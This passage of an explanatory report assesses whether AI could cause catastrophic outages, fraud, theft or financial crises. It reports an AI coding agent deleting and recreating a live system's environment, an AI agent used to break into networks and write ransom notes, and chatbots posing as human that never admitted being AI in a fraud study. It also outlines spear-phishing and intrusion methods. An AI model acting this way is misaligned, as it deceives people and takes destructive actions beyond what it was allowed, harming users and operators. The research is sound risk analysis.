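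If utilities used the same tool on hundreds of lines, one bad forecast could use up the safety margin on all of them during the same storm. *Virtual power plants*, which coordinate home batteries, electric cars and thermostats as if they were one power station, carry a similar risk. The US Department of Energy projects that they could meet 10–20% of peak demand by 2030. If one company controlled a tenth of that capacity, a faulty instruction from its software could shift 1–2% of peak demand within moments.

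### Software that AI writes or installs

AI coding agents can write software and install it on live systems, and at least one has been involved in an outage. The Financial Times reported that in December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let the company's own agent, Kiro, change a system, and the agent deleted and recreated the system's environment. For 13 hours, customers in part of China could not use a tool for tracking their spending. Amazon called this a user error because the engineer involved had wider permissions than expected. The outage was small, but an agent with the same permissions on a more important system could do far more damage.

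Automated changes can go wrong with or without AI. In July 2026, part of Microsoft's Azure cloud failed because software that turns maintenance requests into automatic instructions had wrongly included extra devices, according to W.Media's *Microsoft Azure outage*. Microsoft checks before such work that backup connections will stay up, but this did not prevent the outage.

Companies usually test a change, ask a second engineer to review it, release it to a few machines first and keep a way to undo it. The defect behind Microsoft's November outage got past these defences. The tests used the wrong conditions, a rollout over several weeks did not trigger it, and the normal undo tools could not quickly reverse a change that was months old. Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). AI-written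 code would have to pass through the same defences, probably in much larger amounts.

Suppose one change in 100 contains a serious flaw and the reviewer misses one flaw in ten. A company that makes 10,000 changes a year then has ten failures a year. If coding agents let it make 100,000 changes of the same quality, it has 100. A reviewer that is another copy of the model that wrote the code may overlook the same kinds of mistake. If it misses half of the flaws, the company has 500 failures a year, although its engineers may believe they still have two independent checks.

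### The rush to patch

AI can also contribute to an outage indirectly, by finding security flaws that operators then hurry to fix. The updates that fix these flaws, called *patches*, may change something that other software relies on, so operators normally test them on spare machines first. But once attackers know about a flaw, longer testing gives them more time to break in.

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. They used an AI model, but a person decided where to look and built on a similar bug from 2004, according to a consultant in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). Details leaked two days before the planned announcement, so PHP's maintainers rushed out a fix on 21 October. British and American agencies told organisations to patch their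 systems or take them offline. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services went offline as a precaution, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

About three weeks later, attackers had made millions of attempts, but only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed. Some experts concluded that the danger had been overblown, since the flaws were harder to exploit on a real website than in a demonstration. The rush to patch may also have kept break-ins down, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart afterwards.

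Operators have a growing number of patches to install. Microsoft fixed over 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security firm Qualys in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026). If each fix has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one failure is about 6% with 60 fixes and about 70% with 1,200. If engineers also cut back on testing and the risk from each fix doubles, the chance with 1,200 fixes rises to 91%. These percentages are illustrative, because no customer runs every Microsoft product and many fixes arrive in bundles. Still, a patching routine that was safe enough a year earlier may not be safe enough for the new volume.

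Operators could instead patch only the flaws that matter most. Researchers and companies disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026, and attackers are known to have used 1,363 (1.4%). But operators have to guess which flaws attackers will use. Waiting to patch is also becoming riskier. According to KSL, Google reported in November that attackers were using language models to identify flaws from the patches that fix them.

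Several people connected the November outages to this pressure. Senator Mark Warner said there was good reason to believe that the disruptions were unintended consequences of efforts to make systems safer. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said she suspected that multiple patches had caused the NSA's outage. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* identifies no single cause, but attributes the trouble at banks and the NSA to patches for flaws that AI had found. The evidence varies greatly between outages.

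| Outage | Evidence for a link to rushed patching | Evidence against it, or still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November | Warner's general statement; the defect arrived in a fix | Microsoft rolled the fix out over weeks and ran it for three months. It denies any AI link but did not say what the fix was for |
| FAA, 13 November | Warner's general statement | The FAA blames a bad installation, and L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router |
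| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | The Cato Institute's statement about banks; a software release that morning | The bank mentioned only a software bug |
| NSA, 17 November | A statement by the director of national intelligence; unnamed sources; Neuberger's suspicion | The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance |

Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* attributes the report of a morning software release at JPMorgan to an FBI official cited by Fox Business. A release can contain a security patch, a new feature or both, so the report doesn't show which this one contained.

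The NSA's outage has the strongest link to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected after engineers patched them for the PHP flaws. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites multiple sources who gave the same explanation. This is compatible with the agency's own statement, because engineers often install patches during scheduled maintenance. But AI was only one of several causes. A person had directed the search for the flaws, and a leak had hurried the response.

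The Cato Institute also argues that AI may have prevented something worse, since attackers could have found the same flaws first. That is plausible, and it makes the net effect of AI on outages hard to judge, because nobody can count the break-ins that patches prevented and compare them with the visible outages that followed.

### Shared components

If ten services are each down 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, the probability that all ten are down at once is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. Over the age of the universe, that would amount to a few thousandths of a second of simultaneous downtime.

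Now suppose the ten services share one component, such as a cloud provider's login system, which is down 0.1% of the time. Each service is down another 0.9% of the time because of its own faults, so it still fails about 1% of the time. But all ten are now down together at least 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. This is a correlated failure, and the danger doesn't show in any single service's record. The chance that at least one of the ten is down falls slightly, from 9.6% to 8.7%, so on most days the shared arrangement looks a little better.

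Companies have good reason to share suppliers, since a large cloud provider may well be cheaper and more reliable than anything a small firm could run itself. But one supplier's failure can affect a very large number of customers. Workday, which provides payroll and staff software to more than 11,500 organisations, went down on the evening of the FAA's ground stop and stayed down into Saturday, according to Protos (2026). In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers.

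A shared AI model could cause correlated failures that are harder to notice than a cloud outage. If a hundred utilities buy the same forecasting model and it misjudges an unusual storm, it would keep running and give them all similar wrong forecasts. Comparing forecasts with a neighbouring utility wouldn't reveal the error, because the two would agree.

The usual protection is a second system that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Microsoft had two differently built gateways and moved services between them when one had trouble. But one of these moves put the extra Teams traffic on the email gateway. A backup can therefore pass a problem on if the system that takes over has too little spare capacity. Microsoft now plans to divide its gateway into smaller zones and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to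 a perfect storm* (2026).

Data centres can create a similar problem for the power grid. When the voltage dips, a data centre protects its computers by switching to its own batteries or generators. This is sensible for one building but risky for the grid when dozens do it at once. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused repeated voltage dips, and data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously. The grid suddenly had too much electricity, so its frequency and voltage rose. Operators brought the voltage back down, and no wider blackout followed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, reviewed the incident. A much larger surplus could make generators disconnect to avoid damage, which might then leave the grid with too little power.

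AI contributes to this even if no AI system makes a mistake, because it increases the electricity that data centres use. CSIS forecasts that American data centres will draw 84,000 megawatts by 2030. If a tenth of that disconnected at once, the grid would lose more than five times as much demand as it did in Virginia. The data centres are in different regions and on separate grids, however, so one fault is unlikely to reach them all. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) lists large and fast-changing AI data-centre loads among the emerging challenges for power engineers. One remedy is to require data centres to stay connected through brief voltage dips. Data centres could also help by using less power when the grid is under strain.

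### What would make an outage catastrophic

Microsoft's outage caused an estimated $7 billion in losses. That is seven times the monetary threshold in the American state laws, although the outage would not count under them because no AI system did any of the things they list. The estimated loss is 7% of the Forecasting Research Institute's $100 billion threshold, which the outage would have reached after two weeks at the same daily rate. Losses would probably not build up so evenly, because many offices would switch to phones or a rival service within days, while hospitals would face a growing backlog of patients.

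As with blackouts, much depends on how long repairs take. Microsoft's engineers had intact machines, but they still had to take each server out of service, restart it, patch it, restart it again and return it to use. When servers came back, the backlog of requests overwhelmed some of them again. The NSA faced a similar problem and staggered its employees' arrival for fear that the network couldn't handle everyone signing on at once. A longer outage may create a larger backlog.

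Outages could also overlap. According to Microsoft, the main disruption ended a little over four hours before the FAA's trouble began. If the two had coincided, airlines that rely on Microsoft's email and chat would have had to rearrange thousands of flights without them. Repair teams face the same difficulty if their own messages, manuals or passwords are on the failed system.

Air traffic control has an advantage over most infrastructure because the FAA can make it much safer by keeping aircraft on the ground. On 13 November, some radar and radio channels kept working, essential flights continued, and the ground stop turned a possible danger to passengers into delays and cancellations. A hospital or water company could not stop for five hours as safely.

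## Could AI-enabled fraud and theft reach catastrophic scale?

Unlike blackouts and outages, fraud goes on every day, and most cases affect only the victims and their families. Fraud and theft could become catastrophic if AI let criminals defraud far more people, or if it helped a few skilled thieves empty one very large store of money. Fraud means tricking someone into paying, while theft means taking money without the owner's agreement. Many large thefts also begin with a trick, so an AI system that writes persuasive messages could help with both.

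### What AI changes at each stage

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best inside view of a large fraud operation. It draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims whom gangs had forced to work there. The compounds specialise in *romance-baiting*, in which a stranger befriends the victim over weeks of text messages and then persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform.

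The criminals first have to choose their targets. Compound workers ask new contacts about their jobs, families and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. A language model can do some of this screening by reading public profiles, though these rarely show how much money someone has. It can also use the profiles for *spear-phishing*, which means sending a deceptive message written for one particular person. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a research collection of 14,672 such emails that AI generated from 681 public profiles.

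AI also makes it easier to contact people abroad. Compound workers use it to write fluently in languages they don't speak, including Arabic, Spanish and Italian, and some gangs are trying it for opening messages. Scammers still need accounts to send the messages from, and often pay $70 to $100 for the identity documents used for a profile.

Building trust takes much more work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled first contact and the long friendly conversations that followed. From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Typically, a worker pastes in the victim's messages and copies out a reply. If a victim asks for a video call, a colleague may appear briefly using face-swapping software.

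When the victim is ready to pay, senior staff take over. Insiders consistently described this stage as too important to leave to a machine, because one clumsy answer can waste weeks of work. In other frauds, AI helps most at this stage. A criminal can clone an executive's voice to order an urgent payment, or a grandchild's voice to beg for bail money. Even a perfect clone fails if the employee hangs up and calls the executive back on a number the company already has.

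Finally, the criminals have to move the money before anyone freezes it. Software can split it among thousands of accounts, but somebody has to obtain those accounts and turn the proceeds into money the criminals can spend.

If AI took over all the contact and conversation with victims in the Myanmar division, it would replace about 260 workers and leave about 40. The gang's costs would fall sharply, but its income would grow only if those 40 could handle more victims or the gang retrained some of the 260 to join them.

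### When an attempt pays

An attempt at fraud or theft is worth making when its success rate times the payoff exceeds its cost. If 1% of attempts succeed and each costs $50 in wages, a successful one has to bring in more than $5,000. If software cuts the cost to 50 cents, it has to bring in only more than $50. At that cost, a student with $300 in the bank becomes worth targeting, as do many other people with little to steal.

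This calculation leaves out what the criminal spends after the victim agrees to pay. Suppose each success also costs $200, for a senior worker's time and a bank account in someone else's name. One success then has to cover the hundred attempts plus that $200, so AI lowers the break-even payoff from $5,200 to $250, a factor of 21 instead of 100. The student is barely worth defrauding. Because AI doesn't reduce the $200, any fraud that brings in less than that still loses money.

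Gangs may not yet have got the cost of an attempt down to even 50 cents. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to AI models. Those interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers expected automation to become more attractive as model prices fell and police raided the compounds, which an automated gang would not need.

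AI can also let one person attempt a crime that used to take a team. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to try to extort 17 organisations in about a month. The agent broke into their networks, copied their data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. If all 17 had paid the maximum, the criminal would have made $8.5 million. It would take more than a hundred such campaigns, with every victim paying the maximum, to reach the $1 billion threshold in the American state laws.

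### What experiments have measured

The largest phishing test in this literature involved 9,000 people at a big university. According to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the university worked as well as emails by communications professionals. This fits the 50-cent example, in which AI makes each attempt cheaper without changing the success rate. But an email that succeeds in this test is still far from causing a loss, because clicking a link is often not enough to compromise a computer. Security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads.

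*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) randomly assigned participants to see either three AI-written spear-phishing emails or three that real criminals had sent. Both groups also saw two harmless emails. The researchers asked participants how suspicious and how convincing the emails seemed. They did not send the AI-written emails to the people those emails were written to target, because that would have raised serious ethical concerns. No ethical experiment can measure how often an AI-written message leads someone to hand over their savings, so models of phishing risk such as SaferAI's have to estimate it.

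Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long test of trust that was closer to real fraud. Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day, believing both were human. One was actually an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which made small typing errors and waited before replying. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of participants, compared with 18% for the human partners. Participants also reported significantly more trust in the AI and sent it 70–80% of their messages.

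Only 22 people completed the test, so those percentages represent about ten people and four people. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who may have been much less persuasive than experienced scammers with a quota to meet. They also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app, and some participants may have preferred one to the other. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone $50,000. The test does show that a 2025 model could pass as a friend for a week, even after mistakes such as forgetting the participant's name.

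The companies' safeguards did little to prevent this. The researchers instructed three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to pose as human and then asked whether they were AI. The models never admitted it. The researchers also ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through three commercial content filters, and every flag the filters raised was a false alarm over an innocent remark. One filter caught nearly 98% of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands for money. Romance-baiting conversations, by contrast, read like friendship for weeks, and if a human takes over before anyone mentions a payment, the company that runs the model may never see evidence of a crime.

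### How payment controls limit the total

Since companies can't reliably stop the messages, much depends on keeping criminals from getting the money. If banks checked payments well enough to halve the criminal's success rate, the break-even payoff in the example with cheap attempts would rise only from $250 to $300. Few criminals would give up, although each attempt would yield half as much on average. If banks instead closed criminals' accounts so quickly that each success cost $1,000 instead of $200, the break-even payoff would rise to $1,050, and defrauding the student would lose money however cheap the messages became.

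Freezing one bank account can stop more than one theft, as a case in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) shows. In March 2025, a house buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to an account named in an email that seemed to come from the company handling the sale. The account belonged to another scam victim, whom the criminals had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI had the bank freeze the account. A month later, a similar scam led a city government in Oregon to send over $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank queried the payment, and the city's bank recalled it.

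The FBI team that arranges such freezes handled 3,900 cases in 2025 and stopped $679 million of an attempted $1.16 billion, or 58%. In those cases, someone noticed quickly and the money was still within reach. By comparison, victims reported total losses of nearly $21 billion. Cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of that, and often no bank can reverse such a payment. Criminals can also avoid banks by sending a courier to collect cash, gold or other precious metals. About 725 people told the FBI they had lost a total of $312 million this way.

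A delay on large payments helps if the victim realises the mistake in time, but the victim of a romance-baiting scam may believe in the investment for months. The FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78% of them did not know they were being defrauded. A one-day delay would not have helped those who were unaware, but the FBI estimates that its warnings saved the victims it contacted $226 million, or about $60,000 each.

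Banks can't investigate every payment, because fraud is rare compared with legitimate business. A bank might handle 10 million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. If its software catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly stops one legitimate payment in a thousand, it blocks 90 thefts and delays about 10,000 legitimate payments, or 111 for each theft. If AI increases fraud tenfold, the same software delays only 11 legitimate payments for each theft it stops. The bank then has a much stronger case for tightening its checks, so rising fraud tends to lead banks to adopt controls that limit it, although those controls also delay honest customers' payments.

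### Official losses and AI's share

The FBI received just over a million complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. The bureau also reported losses from scams involving AI for the first time, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). It counted 22,364 complaints about these scams, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses.

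| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Fake job and recruitment schemes | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
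| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

Nearly three-quarters of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, where AI helps scammers keep up thousands of conversations and produce fake celebrity endorsements. People most often associate deepfakes with *business email compromise*, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payment, but only 1% of losses from that crime came from complaints that mentioned AI. Distress scams, which imitate the voice of a relative in trouble, cost victims a little over $5 million.

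These shares probably far understate how often criminals use AI. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and a well-written message looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. The FBI itself says many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes it largely to Southeast Asian gangs. If most of those gangs use AI as routinely as the 34 insiders did, AI played some part in several billion dollars of losses that the official AI figure leaves out.

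But AI didn't necessarily cause the losses in frauds that used it. The compounds made enormous sums before their workers had ChatGPT, and a worker who polishes a message with it might have got the same money without it. The extra loss caused by AI could be smaller than $893 million or several times larger. Measuring it would require comparing similar gangs with and without AI, and no police force collects the data to do that. Total losses are also uncertain because victims don't report all of them. The FBI's figure of $32 million for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, normally excludes lost business and repairs.

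### What experts expect by 2031

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts to forecast the losses reported to the FBI in 2031. The median forecast was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. In the rapid case, the experts saw a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more. Those who forecast high losses argued that old computer systems and human gullibility would give attackers a lasting advantage.

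Both median forecasts imply that cybercrime losses will grow more slowly than they have recently. Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, a rise of about 27% a year, and at that pace they would reach about $86 billion in 2031. The rapid-progress forecast implies growth of 22% a year, and the slow-progress forecast implies 14%. The experts may expect banks to adapt, or they may have been cautious about assuming that such fast growth would continue.

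The difference between the two forecasts is the closest thing here to an expert estimate of AI's uplift to fraud, but it compares rapid AI progress with slow progress, not with a world without AI. In the slow scenario, AI is already a capable assistant, which is all that scam compounds currently need. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. Yet the experts expect reported losses to be only about 50% higher in the rapid scenario, which suggests they think fraud is limited by more than the fraudsters' skill.

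### The $6.3 billion theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. That equals the losses of 300,000 average victims in the FBI's figures and is seven times the year's AI-related losses. The previous record was the $1.5 billion that hackers took from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

The theft took months to prepare, according to a summary of the company's initial report by the news site The Block. In June, a Binance engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. The security team noticed, replaced his computer and changed his passwords, but the attackers had already learned his role and who his colleagues were. In September, they posed as executives of another company and put a second employee through a fake recruitment process. He downloaded a coding assignment that infected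 his work computer.

On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more engineers' machines. One of those engineers had permission to install software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run a program that made the exchange's systems approve the withdrawals. They didn't have to break the cryptography that protects the coins or steal the secret keys.

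Before Binance published this account, The National reported that there was no evidence of AI use in the attack. But according to the company, an AI tool served as bait in June, and a compromised one helped the attackers move between computers in October. Neither detail shows that an AI system planned or carried out the theft, or that the attackers needed the compromised tool to reach the other engineers' machines. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of an AI security firm, told the journalists Yaffe-Bellany and Volz that North Korea had hackers capable of such a theft before AI, and that AI tools now let many more groups attempt one.

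The FBI publicly blamed North Korea two days after the theft (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The analytics firm Chainalysis had already reached the same conclusion, partly because the thieves mixed the stolen coins with the proceeds of an earlier hack. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, another analytics firm, agreed that North Korea was probably responsible but noted that its hackers are usually faster at moving money and better at avoiding freezes. Kim Jong Un's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

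The thieves needed speed because every transfer was public. The Business Times' *Binance finishes covering US$6.3 billion of customer tokens stolen in hack* cites Elliptic's count of more than 20,000 digital wallets and at least 65,000 transactions within a week, about one every ten seconds. That indicates automation, which does not require AI. Other companies could still freeze part of the haul because some of it was in *stablecoins*, digital coins whose issuers can block transfers. Binance said it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. Getting money back is slower. Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost* reports that the exchange recovered its first $27.8 million in December, about 1% of the frozen amount.

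Mass fraud and a theft like this are limited by different things. To steal another million dollars, a scam compound has to find more victims, and each one may alert a bank by complaining. The Binance attackers needed access to a handful of employees' computers. After that, the loss depended on how much money the exchange's systems could release before someone stopped the theft. Exchanges can reduce that amount by keeping more of their coins in *cold wallets*, which have no internet connection, but customers then wait longer for withdrawals.

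### What kind of catastrophe fraud could be

The Binance theft alone was more than six times the state laws' financial threshold. It probably still falls outside their definition, because people appear to have directed it and the laws cover only unsupervised theft by AI. Thieves would need to take 16 times as much to reach the $100 billion threshold used by the Forecasting Research Institute and by MIT and Queensland. Few institutions hold that much money where one set of stolen permissions could release it, and banks can often reverse transfers that exchanges cannot.

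Gradual losses could reach $100 billion sooner. Assuming the experts' forecasts rise in a straight line between the years they were asked about, reported losses from 2026 to 2031 total about $217 billion with slow AI progress and $312 billion with rapid progress. The gap of about $95 billion is rough because medians for separate years don't strictly add up, and it covers only losses reported to the FBI. Worldwide losses are larger. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. Yet most developers' safety thresholds concern what a model could do in a cyberattack, though Jackson and colleagues point out that Meta's also cover large-scale fraud.

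Fraud could also do damage out of proportion to the sums stolen if people stopped trusting ordinary payments, messages and calls. The Binance case offers some reassurance. The exchange promised within hours to cover its customers' losses, and it later repaid them in full from its profits and emergency funds. It suspended withdrawals, then reopened them in phases from 3 November, and soon afterwards it said that hourly deposits exceeded withdrawals. An exchange without $6.3 billion to spare could not have promised to cover the losses, and its customers would have had good reason to rush to withdraw their money.

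AI-enabled fraud is therefore most likely to become catastrophic through accumulated losses, and the evidence for this route is the strongest. It is also the easiest to overlook, because the damage may never look like an emergency on any single day.

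## Could AI set off a financial crisis?

A financial crisis starts when many people or firms want cash at once and can't get it. They sell what they own at whatever price they can get, or stop lending, and businesses that were healthy a week earlier may struggle to pay wages. AI could contribute in three ways. Trading or lending systems built on similar models could withdraw from markets at the same time, a false report could start a run on a bank, or an attack or outage could stop payments that other firms are waiting for. All of these problems existed before AI, so the risk from AI is how much it adds to their likelihood or severity.

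A fall in the share prices of AI companies is a separate risk, because investors who overestimated these companies' profits would lose money even if no bank or trader used AI. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, warned in November 2025 that market sentiment could shift abruptly if AI companies' earnings disappointed. A year later, Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the biggest builders of AI data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. A crash in these shares could make the other dangers worse, because investors with heavy losses have less cash to buy what others are selling.

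### Trading systems that react alike

When a price drops, bargain hunters usually buy, but forced sales by investors who have borrowed can overwhelm them. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own, borrows $90 million and buys $100 million of bonds. If bond prices fall 5%, the fund's own stake halves to $5 million. Lenders who allow nine borrowed dollars for each of the fund's own will now lend it only $45 million, so it has to sell $45 million of bonds, nearly half of what it holds. Those sales push prices down for every similar fund. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a mild case from November, when hedge funds cutting their borrowing helped push up the French government's borrowing costs. The report does not attribute this case to AI.

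AI could make traders trade more alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 invented market situations. They set aside the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The rest of the trades were still correlated across models, and more strongly between more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation.

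If traders' leftovers are independent, they largely cancel out in a big market. If they have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for one trader and N is the number of traders. The first term shrinks as traders join, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues put the second term at 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, so even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half the variance. The link with capability is less certain than this, because it rests on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models.

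In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how many similar traders it takes to cause a crash. They first gave three models 300 shares each and a series of market snapshots, some with an unsourced headline saying that the company was under investigation. DeepSeek's and Google's models sold every time they saw the headline, and OpenAI's sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

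The researchers then simulated a market with up to 800 agents that followed these measured choices, each deciding once every four minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below the share's true value of $100. Without AI agents, the false headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 agents following DeepSeek's choices, the price crashed by at least 5% in 2% of runs. It crashed in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 300. The agents could also deepen a crash that had another cause. In a simulated fall about the size of the 2010 Flash Crash, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion from US markets, 400 DeepSeek agents increased the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%.

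Exchanges already use trading halts to guard against this. In the version Wang and Saxena modelled, the price of a large American stock cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and if it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses. The pause never began in 300 runs with the false headline, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the five-minute average fell along with the price. A faster rule, which froze the agents' orders after a sharp fall within one minute, cut the average drop from about 9.6% to 1.1%. But with an automatic order to sell after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 tests, because each wave of sales triggered the next.

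The simulated share was thinly traded, so $12 million of sales over ten minutes moved its price by 2.6%. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That number is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but they would all have to trade the same stock based on one model's decisions. When each agent traded on its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did in 97%. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, found no studies of the agents' market impact at scale, and it treats simulations as a way to generate hypotheses.

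In the simulation the price also recovered within minutes, because the bargain hunters always had money. A real crash becomes a crisis if it lasts long enough to force indebted funds to sell, or if the likely buyers are in debt too. A trading halt gives everyone time to think but no extra cash, so selling can resume as soon as the market reopens.

Lenders can also withdraw their money together. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a borrower with eight AI creditors whose loans came due in four waves. The borrower could have repaid them all if they had waited for its investments to mature. It defaulted in 29 of 35 runs, and in 26 of those it defaulted before its first investments had paid out.

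### False reports and bank runs

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend most of the money for years. A small invented bank might look like this:

| What the bank owns | Amount | Where the money came from | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10 million | Deposits | $100 million |
| Government bonds it can sell today at full value | $20 million | The owners' capital | $10 million |
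| Loans it can sell today for 70 cents on the dollar | $80 million | | |
| Total | $110 million | Total | $110 million |

The bank is *solvent*, meaning it owns more than it owes. If customers withdraw 30% of their deposits, they use up its cash and bonds, and it then has to sell loans at a loss of 30 cents on the dollar. By the time withdrawals reach 53%, it has sold $33 million of loans and lost $10 million on them, which wipes out the owners' capital. It can no longer repay everyone who stayed, although it was solvent that morning. A customer who expects more than half of the others to leave should therefore leave too, even if she knows the report that frightened them was false.

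AI makes such a report cheaper to produce and easier to believe. One person could fake a recording of the bank's chief executive and run hundreds of social media accounts posing as customers who are having trouble withdrawing money. The report still has to reach customers with large deposits, and they have to withdraw their money before the bank or its regulator can convincingly deny it.

Recent bank runs were fast even without help from AI. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day, and researchers found that Twitter had fuelled the run. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, cite payments data showing run-like withdrawals at 22 American banks that month. A few large depositors drove these withdrawals, and the banks tended to have weak balance sheets. A false report would therefore probably do the most damage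 at a bank whose customers already have reason to worry.

Rajan and Ruaño simulated bank runs by having a language model decide for each depositor whether to withdraw and what to post for others to read. They adjusted the network between depositors to match Twitter activity in March 2023. The risk that a second bank would fail rose sharply when the rate of information spillover from the first bank's customers to its own was around 0.10. Uninsured depositors withdrew far more than insured ones. They call the simulation a proof of concept, not a calibrated forecast.

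Fu and colleagues also simulated a bank with fifteen AI depositors and twelve rounds of decisions. It failed in 77% of runs, although nobody spread a false report and the bank could have survived if the depositors had kept their money in. When depositors could form coalitions and promise one another to stay, failures fell to 26%. The 77% isn't an estimate of how often real banks would fail, because the researchers chose finances that allowed the bank to either survive or fail. The design can also turn mild doubt into withdrawals, since each depositor gave a probability of withdrawing and the software then used it to draw the action at random. A depositor that gives 5% every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at least once in twelve rounds. Results also varied by model, with the bank failing in every run for four of the seven and in none for DeepSeek's.

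*Deposit insurance*, a guarantee that customers will get their money back if the bank fails, removes their reason to run. In the United States it generally covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, which protects most households but only a small part of the $5 million a company might keep there for wages. If insured customers stay calm and everyone else leaves, the invented bank survives if at least 47% of its deposits are insured. Insurance does not prevent a run on a bank that depends on a few large customers.

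A central bank can also lend cash against the bank's loans, so the bank doesn't have to sell them at a loss. If the central bank lent 80 cents on the dollar, the invented bank could pay out 94% of its deposits. But the central bank has to value the loans first. If customers withdraw $10 million an hour, the invented bank has three hours before it must start selling loans, which may be too little time to value them unless the bank arranged the borrowing in advance. And if the report is partly true and many of the loans are bad, the central bank may not lend enough against them.

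### Payments that stop

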